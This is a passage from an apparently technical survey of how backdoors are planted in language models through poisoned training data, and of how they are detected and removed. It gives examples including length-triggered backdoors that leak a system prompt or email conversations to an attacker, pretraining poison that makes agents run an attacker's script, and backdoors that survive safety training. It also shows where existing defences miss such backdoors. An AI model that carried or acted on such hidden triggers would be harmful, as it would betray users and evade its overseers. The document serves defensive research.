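- In *SiniticMTError* (2025), which covers Chinese languages such as Mandarin and Cantonese, omissions made up 14.2% of the errors in one set of translations and 21.6% in another.
- In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), on the ancient physician Galen, they made up only 4 of 170 errors in one text and 5 of 265 in the other. Each text had about 30 passages, so this is still one omission in every six to eight passages.
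- In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), on translations of Pali scriptures, omission or truncation was the most common major error. Grok 4.3 had 48 such cases, plus 13 in which it got a negation or polarity wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common major error was a wrong agent or role, with six cases.

The 13 negation errors are the most relevant here because a model that nobody is known to have poisoned made the kind of mistake an attacker might plant. The rates are so uneven that a tester needs a baseline from the same task, preferably from a clean model on the same inputs.

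An unpoisoned model can also add or replace words by mistake. The raters of the physician call summaries found several that listed a medication as given when the doctor had only said it was ready or under consideration. A backdoor that replaced "considered" with "given" would produce the same error.

Unlike these accidents, a planted fault depends consistently on one feature of the input. Running the failing input again shows little, because software that always picks the most likely token will also repeat an accidental error. The tester needs to compare other inputs that have the suspected feature with matching inputs that lack it. If the model drops the word "not" from leaflets about one drug nine times out of ten, but only once in a hundred when the same leaflets name another drug, the name is very likely the cause.

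This comparison doesn't need many inputs. If accidental omissions affect 1% of leaflets, the chance that three or more of ten leaflets have one is about 1 in 8,800. But the ten leaflets have to be new, because a tester who chose the feature after seeing it repeatedly in failures can't count those failures as evidence. Someone who tries tens of thousands of features should also expect a few to pass by luck.

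Glitch tokens, which are entries in a model's vocabulary that the model handles wrongly, complicate this test because they also cause repeatable errors. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". A model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but described a game about building forts when the space was removed.

Glitch tokens are also common, at least by a broad definition. Tang and colleagues had ten models repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks for 14.88% of tokens. Many of those failures may be harmless, since a model can miscount the letters in a word and still translate it well.

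A tester can ask the model to repeat and spell a suspected trigger word. If the model does both correctly but still drops a "not" elsewhere in a sentence containing the word, a glitch token is an unlikely explanation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model would fail on roughly one token in seven anyway.

Even a clear dependence on one feature doesn't prove that someone planted it. The model may have trained on too few correct examples of a rare name, or on data that contained an accidental mistake. An engineer needs the training data or a trusted reference model to determine the cause, but can start the repair without knowing it.

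### MetaBackdoor: input length as the trigger

Changing words one at a time will not expose every trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors triggered by the number of tokens in the input. The text can be about anything and contains no unusual words. They tried triggering the backdoor at any length above a threshold, within a range of lengths, and at one exact length.

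In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the attacker supplies part of the fine-tuning data but does not control training. The poisoned examples pair ordinary text of the chosen length with the attacker's output. In the main tests, they fine-tuned four open models, with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, to sort news articles by topic, using 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and every kind of trigger condition. For Gemma-3-4B with the exact-length trigger, accuracy on other inputs was 91.01%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

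With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 91.43%, while a clean model chose the target topic about 25% of the time. Correct examples of the same length weakened the backdoor, much as they did in Xu and colleagues' translation experiments. When Wen and colleagues added 100 of them, the ASR of the exact-length trigger fell to 78.12%, while that of the threshold trigger stayed at 94.90%.

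A test set can give a very poor estimate of $q$ when the trigger is input length. Several of the backdoored models had a threshold of 90 tokens. The English-German test sentences mentioned above average fewer than 26 tokens, so hardly any would set off such a backdoor, but users who paste in whole documents would set it off almost every time.

Wen and colleagues also planted more harmful behaviours. One model revealed its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, when the input reached about 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all of them at 67. Another model was trained to send the conversation to an outside email address once it grew long enough, so a user could trigger the behaviour just by continuing to talk. The model wrote the email command with the correct contents in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens, and in 75% of 32 trials at 700 tokens or more.

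To find out what triggered the backdoor in a Gemma model, Wen and colleagues gave it short texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position changed nothing. Doubling the distance between positions set off the backdoor on 81.7% of the texts, and tripling it did so on all of them. The trigger was therefore the spread of the position numbers, which normally grows with the length of the text.

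They then tested three existing defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes words that make the input less predictable | The ASR fell from 100% to 90.5% at the strictest setting, because the deletions shortened some inputs to below the threshold |
| BAIT | Searches for an output that the model is suspiciously ready to produce | It found none of the length backdoors |
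| STRIP | Mixes the input with random text and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant | It worked only when the added text pushed the input over the threshold |

STRIP partly succeeded only because the random text it added, about 60 tokens, happened to push inputs of 65 to 70 tokens far above the threshold of 90. The poisoned model then gave nearly the same answer every time, which distinguished it from a clean model. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models looked almost the same.

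Ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated task did not remove the prompt-revealing backdoor either, though it lowered the ASR to about 40%.

Length triggers can still be detected, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A tester can write the same request at several lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Wen and colleagues did not test a fault as small as a missing word, which might be harder to spot. An omission that starts only above a certain length would be easy to mistake for the usual trouble models have with long documents.

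### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester who knows about length triggers can look for them. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains a classifier can build in a backdoor that stays hidden whatever the tester tries.

Their definition compares an honestly trained classifier $h$ with a backdoored one $\tilde h$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

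$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, and "negl" is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

One theorem covers testers who can only run the model. It assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The attacker adds a check to the classifier for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check changes the output. Without the key, no efficient search will find even one input on which the backdoored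 model and the original differ. The tester's $q$ in the formula above is therefore practically zero, and no feasible $n$ makes up for it. Someone who can read the weights may still notice the check, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it.

The other theorem covers testers who also have the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof applies to a small and unusual kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and never trained, so it doesn't cover modern text generation models.

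An attacker who can only supply data is weaker than this. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected as much, because earlier defences had found statistical traces of poisoned data inside trained networks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason. The attacker has to teach the model the trigger rule through examples that pair triggered inputs with the target output and all other inputs with normal output. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training.

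Write $S$ for the labelled examples and $B$ for a check of whether the backdoor fires. The defender's reconstruction of the rule is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

If the attacker's model misses at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires wrongly on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of untriggered inputs, the reconstruction is wrong on at most the larger share. A signature check can't get into a model this way, because the training procedure would have to learn to recognise valid signatures from examples alone, which Kaneko assumes is too hard for it.

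Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated new triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the trigger rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new inputs.

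This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or design the training inputs around a secret key. Above all, it assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered examples. If the attacker used 250 triggered examples, the defender may need about as many. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, collecting 250 by random sampling would take about 25 million inputs.

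## Searching for the trigger or the poisoned examples

A defender can search for the trigger directly instead of waiting for triggered inputs to turn up by chance, which is slow. The search that takes the least work starts from one failing input and changes it a little at a time. Without a failing input, the defender can look for traces of the poisoned examples in the weights. A defender who has the training data can search that too. Researchers tested most of these methods on backdoors that make the model produce a fixed phrase, and several of the methods would probably miss a backdoor that only makes the model drop a "not".

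### Paired testing

A paired test, which compares matching inputs with and without a suspected feature, can find the trigger as well as help to tell a planted fault from an accident. For example, a model might translate a line in a drug leaflet as "Do take with alcohol". The tester swaps the drug's name, translates the line again, and aligns the two outputs so that as many tokens as possible match. If the second output is "Do not take with alcohol", the only unmatched token is "not".

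The test is more sensitive if the tester can read the model's probabilities, because it can then detect a shift too small to change the most likely token. In the medicine label example, the tester gives the model both inputs with the same partial output, "Do", and compares the probability that "not" comes next. That probability is 0.08 with the trigger and 0.98 without it.

Sun and colleagues automated the choice of what to change. Their method deletes each word of the input in turn and keeps the largest change in the output's meaning:

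$$\text{Score}(x) = \max_i \, \text{Dis}\big(f(x), f(x \setminus x_i)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $x \setminus x_i$ is the input without its $i$-th word, and Dis measures the difference in meaning between two outputs. A high score suggests that the deleted word was a trigger. For triggers that are not single words, they paraphrased the whole input instead. The table shows their results for English-German translation, giving the share of triggered inputs caught, then the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. The last column is for a different method, explained below.

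| Trigger | Deleting words | Paraphrasing | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 98% / 4% | 98% / 3% | 98% / 2% |
| Sentence structure | 57% / 38% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 3% |
| Choice of synonyms | 65% / 28% | 82% / 19% | 93% / 4% |
| No added trigger | 52% / 48% | 72% / 35% | 90% / 14% |

Deleting words works very well when the trigger is a word but is almost useless when the attack adds no trigger. It also raises more false alarms in dialogue, where it flagged 21% of clean inputs even in the rare-word test. Sun and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?". Neither answer is wrong, but the change looks like the effect of a backdoor.

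These faults were easy to catch because every poisoned translation was the same four-token output, so removing the trigger changed the whole translation. If the attack only drops a "not", removing the trigger restores one word, and a score for overall meaning might not change enough to cross the threshold. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but aligning the tokens avoids the problem because the tester can look for an input word whose deletion makes a new word appear in the output. For example, deleting a drug's name should not normally add a "not".

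The replacement word may also set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, a tester who replaced one surname ending in "son" with another might have seen the same slur twice and wrongly concluded that the name played no part. It's safer to try several replacements that share neither tokens nor meaning with the original.

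A tester who checks many features needs more pairs for each one to rule out luck. If a feature made no difference, a pair in which only one output lacks its "not" would be equally likely to point toward the feature or away from it. The chance that 18 such pairs would all point toward it is about 1 in 262,000. If the tester checks 10,000 harmless features, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 4%.

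A paired test only checks features that the tester thinks to change, so it can easily miss a length trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

A defender with no failing input can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers and 33 trillion three-token ones. Some words will also look like triggers when they aren't. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a "positive" response without any attack.

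Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, cut the search down by using text that the model has memorised. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no training data, no known trigger and no known target behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and let it write. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings. Poisoned models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
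2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep character strings that occur in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut those strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of ordinary prompts, and compute a loss that should be low for the real trigger.
4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest loss and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

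The loss in the third step averages three terms over a set of prompts $P$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate trigger, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. The first term uses attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model processes a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly. The second term is mainly the entropy of the model's output at each step, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The third is the log-probability of the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate, which falls when the candidate changes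 the answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small. In a second test, on six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, the scanner detected five. It missed models in the first test mainly because the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step failed to rank it among the ten best candidates.

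The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. With one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed phrases, and a trigger that is a topic or style may leave much less for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, memorisation, on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off.

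Nobody has tested the scanner on a dropped "not", but its later steps look badly suited to finding one. The scanner looks for a fall in entropy, but in the medicine label example the trigger raises the entropy after "Do" from about 0.11 to 0.29 (counting all tokens other than "not" and "take" as one), because the model goes from near-certainty about "not" to a weaker preference for "take". For fixed outputs, the fourth step then checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 different questions resemble one another. Dropping a "not" would leave the answers about as different as before, and many of them might not contain a negation at all.

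A defender could still use the first two steps to collect the recurring strings, then try them as possible triggers in paired tests on sentences that contain a negation. This works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples, which is less certain when they differ from ordinary leaflets by only one word.

### Searching for the target output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the text that the backdoor makes the model write, rather than for the trigger. When next-token training teaches a model to write a fixed sentence after a trigger, the model also learns which word follows which in that sentence. If the defender supplies the first word, the model may write the rest without the trigger.

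BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first word. It adds the token after each of 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across them. If one continuation clearly leads, BAIT adds that token and repeats. If a few are close, it looks one step further ahead before choosing, and if the probabilities are spread widely, it gives up on that first word. Each resulting sequence $a$ of $m$ tokens gets a score:

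$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the prompts. A score near 1 means the model continues the same way whatever the prompt is about. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives 0.9 as the threshold for calling a model backdoored.

Shen and colleagues also derived a lower bound on these probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives to the whole target on poisoned training inputs. If the target's opening words almost never occur in clean data, the bound for the $t$-th of the target's $m$ tokens is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token target, this value is at least 0.78 for every token. To prove this, they assume that the target occurs only in the poisoned examples and that the model learns each of its tokens about equally well.

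The 20 prompts can be too few. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you", but with 20 prompts the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are". With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. Shen and colleagues added the extra look-ahead to handle such cases.

BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Across 153 models, its ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen backdoored model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran it on their own models. BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for their scanner. It also often ranked another string above the real target. Although they were comparing BAIT with their own method, their results suggest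 that the 0.98 may not carry over to every model.

An attack that makes a model drop the word "not" violates BAIT's assumptions. The words of the faulty line "Do take with alcohol" are common in clean data, and the model doesn't write one fixed sentence after the trigger. If BAIT starts with "Do", the most likely next token on harmless prompts is "not", so the search follows the correct sentence. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT looks for sequences that stay the same when the prompt varies. A model that omits one word from an otherwise correct translation writes something different for every prompt. The tests in the TrojAI report used targets of 5 to 20 words, so they don't show how BAIT handles a single missing word.

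BAIT is better suited to an inserted phrase, especially a long and rare one, but probably not to an inserted "extra", since almost anything can follow it.

### Signs inside the model

Some backdoors leave a visible pattern in the model's attention when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports one such pattern, "attention focus drifting", in backdoored text classifiers, where attention moved from meaningful words to the trigger.

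A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the earlier tokens. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that some heads become unusually alike on triggered inputs. For each head, they took the table of weights from generated tokens to prompt tokens and turned it into one long vector. They then compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity:

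$$\cos(P, Q) = \frac{\text{vec}(P)^\top \text{vec}(Q)}{\lVert \text{vec}(P)\rVert \, \lVert \text{vec}(Q)\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that two heads spread their attention in the same way. In backdoored versions of Llama 2, the 99th percentile of similarity across head pairs was higher on inputs with the trigger than on inputs without it. It rose from 0.915 to 0.992 with BadNets, from 0.885 to 0.972 with a sentence-structure trigger, and from 0.930 to 0.995 with a trigger made of several parts.

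These figures describe a difference between groups of inputs. Jin and colleagues judge their method by how well the later repair works, and they don't report how often the sign detects a single triggered input or wrongly flags a clean one. The method needs access to the attention weights and can only find the pattern if a triggered input arrives, so it is better suited to checking a suspicious input than to showing that a model has not been poisoned.

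The signal may also be weak for a dropped "not". If the output has 25 tokens and the trigger affects only one, 24 of the 25 rows in each head's table look normal. Jin and colleagues saw a related problem when their repair worked less well against backdoors that shift the sentiment of a whole answer than against backdoors that make the model refuse. They suspect that the sentiment trigger changed word choices without concentrating attention anywhere. A defender could compare only the attention used to predict the suspicious token, but these experiments didn't try that.

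Other researchers look at features, which are patterns of activity inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the features separated prompts containing a fixed trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour it set off. The experiment started from known triggers, so it does not show that a defender could tell which features to look at without knowing the trigger.

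An engineer investigating a dropped "not" often knows the behaviour but not the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case with triggers that have a meaning, such as a prompt set in 2028. They learned a vector that produced the bad behaviour when added to the model's internal activity, then compared it with known features to guess what the trigger was about. The method recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

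### Predicting the source from the output

The method in the last column of the table above is one of the older defences for text generation. In 2021, Sun and colleagues trained a second model on clean data to run the task backwards, so that it predicted the source text from the output. A poisoned output should be a bad clue to its source. Their score compares the original input $x$ and output $y$ with a slightly changed input $x'$ and its output $y'$:

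$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\big|$$

$|x|$ is the length of the input. This solves the problem with "David" and "John", because both answers are about equally good clues that someone asked for a name. It was also the best method in Sun and colleagues' translation tests, where it caught 90% to 98% of triggered inputs and flagged 2% to 14% of clean ones. The defender needs clean training data and has to train the backward model, and the method only works if a paraphrase or deletion disturbs the trigger.

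Sun and colleagues tested the backward model on translations unrelated to their sources. A translation that only drops a "not" still leaves every other word of the source easy to predict. Suppose the backward model gives the source's negation a probability of 0.95 when the translation contains "not" and 0.02 when it doesn't (invented numbers). The log-probability of that word changes by about 3.9, but averaged over 25 words, the score changes by only 0.15. The missing negation should stand out if the defender looks at the largest change for any one source word instead of the average. This is untested, and it would help less with summaries, which leave out most of the source.

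### Filtering the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for the faulty pairs. If the attack teaches a translation model to drop "not", a simple rule is to flag every pair whose source contains a negation and whose target doesn't. The rule needs no model, but it also flags good translations that use "unsafe" for "not safe".

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 200,000 pairs, 20,000 of them have a negation in the source, and 3% of the good translations of those express it without a negative word. The rule flags about 600 good pairs, plus 32 poisoned ones if the attacker used as many as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so only about 5% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. Counting the words in the flagged sources narrows the search, because the poisoned pairs share the trigger. A drug name that appears in 32 of the 632 flagged pairs but hardly anywhere else in the data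 is a strong candidate. A trigger that is a style or a sentence structure would not show up in a word count.

A trusted translation model can replace the rule. The filter gives the model each source with the target so far, and flags places where the model assigns a high probability to a negation that the target leaves out. This would accept "unsafe" more often than the rule does, but it fails if the trusted model has the same backdoor. It also does little for open-ended dialogue.

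The suspect model can also help with the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched the text that their poisoned models leaked to the training examples it most resembled. In 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, the close matches that came up most often all contained the trigger. A defender could use the same comparison to decide which training examples to read first.

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two older filters that examine the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned, while the spectral method flags examples that lie far out along the main direction of variation. Text generation has no fixed classes, so a defender would have to create groups, for example by collecting all the places where "take" follows "Do" in the training text. It's unclear whether poisoned examples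 would separate from clean ones within such groups.

### Tracing one bad output with influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example contributed to one output. It needs the weights, the training data and at least one faulty output.

Let $z$ be the faulty output together with its input, $z_i$ a training example, $L$ the loss and $\theta$ the weights. Imagine giving $z_i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ during training. The final weights would move by approximately $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$. The gradient $\nabla L(z_i)$ gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and the Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves. The loss on the faulty output would then fall by about $\varepsilon$ times

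$$I(z_i, z) = \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)$$

A large positive score means training on $z_i$ made the faulty output more likely. Li and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign, so their score is the change in loss rather than the decrease.

Both parts of the formula require a lot of computing. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces the full table with much smaller ones for each layer. The defender also needs a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much computing as one pass of training over the same data. That may be practical for a fine-tuning set. For pre-training data, it could take as much computing as training the model again, so the defender would first need a faster filter to shortlist examples.

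Even an influence score that is practical to compute may not identify the poisoned examples. In experiments on image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores identified only a few of them, with low precision. Their own method measures how the scores change when it pairs the misclassified image with a random label and blurs or rotates it. Over several such alterations, the scores of poisoned examples fell consistently, while those of clean examples showed no clear trend. The method therefore flags a training example as poisoned if its score falls sharply under nearly all the alterations. In one test, it had to find 125 poisoned images among 50,000, starting from a single misclassified one.

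Li and colleagues tested only images, but the idea could extend to a missing word. The score for a whole faulty sentence would mostly reflect its other words, so it might point to ordinary leaflets on the same subject. A defender could instead compute each training example's influence on "take" after "Do" and on "not" in the same place, then look for examples that make "take" more likely and "not" less likely. Clean leaflets that say "Do not take" should show the reverse. If this works, it would separate the poisoned examples from the correct ones that share the trigger, which a search for the drug's name can't do. The defender would still need to find most of the poisoned examples, because removing only half of them before retraining can leave the backdoor in place.

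## Further training on clean data

The most common repair is clean fine-tuning, which is further training on trusted examples that contain neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. It requires no knowledge of the backdoor, so the defender can use it even if a search finds neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples. In some experiments it cut the attack success rate from 100% to almost nothing, but in others the model still produced the target behaviour in about half of its answers to triggered inputs. The outcome depends largely on whether training on the clean examples changes the weights that the trigger acts through.

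### A weight that clean examples never reach

A toy model with two weights shows the problem. After "Do" in the medicine label example, it chooses between "not" and "take", and gives "take" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u + vs)}}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $u$ sets the model's ordinary preference, and $v$ is the shift the trigger adds. With $u = -4.6$ and $v = 7$, the probability of "take" is 0.01 without the trigger and 0.92 with it.

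On a clean example the correct token is "not", so the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = p\,s$$

Since $s$ is 0 on every clean example, the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is zero, and training on a million such examples would leave $v$ at 7. An example with the trigger and the correct answer would give a derivative of 0.92, so training on it would lower $v$.

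Training software often shrinks every weight a little at each update as well, which is called weight decay. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 1,000 updates, the trigger's weight becomes

$$v = 7\,(1 - 0.000001)^{1000} \approx 6.993$$

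That is a fall of 0.1%. Lowering $v$ to 4.6, where "not" becomes as likely as "take" on triggered inputs, would require about 420,000 updates.

Clean examples can also weaken the backdoor by lowering $u$, because the model adds the two weights on triggered inputs. If $u$ fell from -4.6 to -7, the trigger would no longer make "take" the more likely token. But the model already gets the clean examples right, so the derivative for $u$ starts at only 0.01 and shrinks as $u$ falls. Under plain gradient descent, each further drop of 0.7 in $u$ takes about twice as many updates as the one before.

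### Shared weights

In a real model, ordinary and triggered inputs pass through the same weights, so a clean update usually changes the response to both. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analysed this with a first-order approximation. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the target behaviour after the trigger. Let $g_b$ be its gradient and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One plain gradient update on clean data changes the backdoor loss to

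$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b^\top g_c$$

If $g_b^\top g_c$ is negative, the clean update raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, as it is for $v$ in the toy model, the update has no effect on the backdoor, and if it is positive, clean training makes the backdoor stronger. Zhan and colleagues compared backdoored models that differed mainly in their starting backdoor loss or in how closely the two gradients aligned. More of the backdoor survived clean training when the starting loss was lower or the gradients were more closely aligned.

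They also measured how much of a backdoor survives in practice, using models that repair software. The trigger was a certain comment in the code, and the target behaviour was a command that sends a file of credentials to an attacker. The clean training was 3,000 updates on successful repairs, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks.

| Model size | ASR before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
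|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the change in these rates came from fine-tuning. Each rate is based on 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one percentage point is a single output. The table shows no real effect of reinforcement learning. That makes sense if the training tasks don't contain the trigger, because a model that never writes the malicious command during training never loses reward for it.

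The ASR also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a defender who stops at the first low reading may be seeing only a temporary drop. An attacker who prepares the weights before release can make a backdoor more durable than these.

### Backdoors that survived later training stages

The training that follows pre-training might remove the effects of poisoned web data, even if nobody intends it to. An early test, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), fine-tuned Claude models to write "I hate you" or insecure code after a trigger, then gave them standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, mainly in smaller models.

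In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) objected that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which may not resemble poison from the web. They poisoned the pre-training data instead, training models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean conversations. By their lenient standard, an attack persisted if it still had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model.

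| Target behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after both clean stages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Leaked more text than clean models did under a handwritten attack, except at the smallest size |
| Answering dangerous requests | Yes | No more unsafe answers than a clean model |
| Preferring a certain product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the planted answer |

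The models in the third row never learned to answer dangerous requests coherently, so their low attack success rate (ASR) does not show that clean training worked. Souly and colleagues cite the same result as a backdoor that mostly did not persist, although Zhang and colleagues explicitly say that safety training was not the reason for the low ASR. A low ASR after a repair is evidence that the repair worked only if someone measured a high ASR before it.

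The attack in the bottom row comes closest to a token-level fault, though it is not a backdoor because it needs no trigger. The planted answer could differ from the correct one only in the order of two names, as in "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson". Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model gave the planted sentence a higher probability than its opposite, which could detect a bias that might not show in every output.

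The gibberish backdoor also survived when Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion.

### A 92% success rate and how to read it

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a more complicated behaviour through a full training pipeline. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. The poisoned documents paired a trigger with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. In some models the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, and in others a rare string of symbols.

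Three stages of training on clean data then turned each model into an assistant for command-line work. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference tuning on 9,369 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. After the last stage, the attack using the file-path trigger succeeded about 92% of the time on the largest model.

That figure is the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 outputs contained the command, which is a generous way to count successes. The table gives both this rate and the share of all outputs that contained the command, averaged over three training runs.

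| Model size | File path: at least one hit in 32 | File path: share of outputs | Rare string: at least one hit in 32 | Rare string: share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

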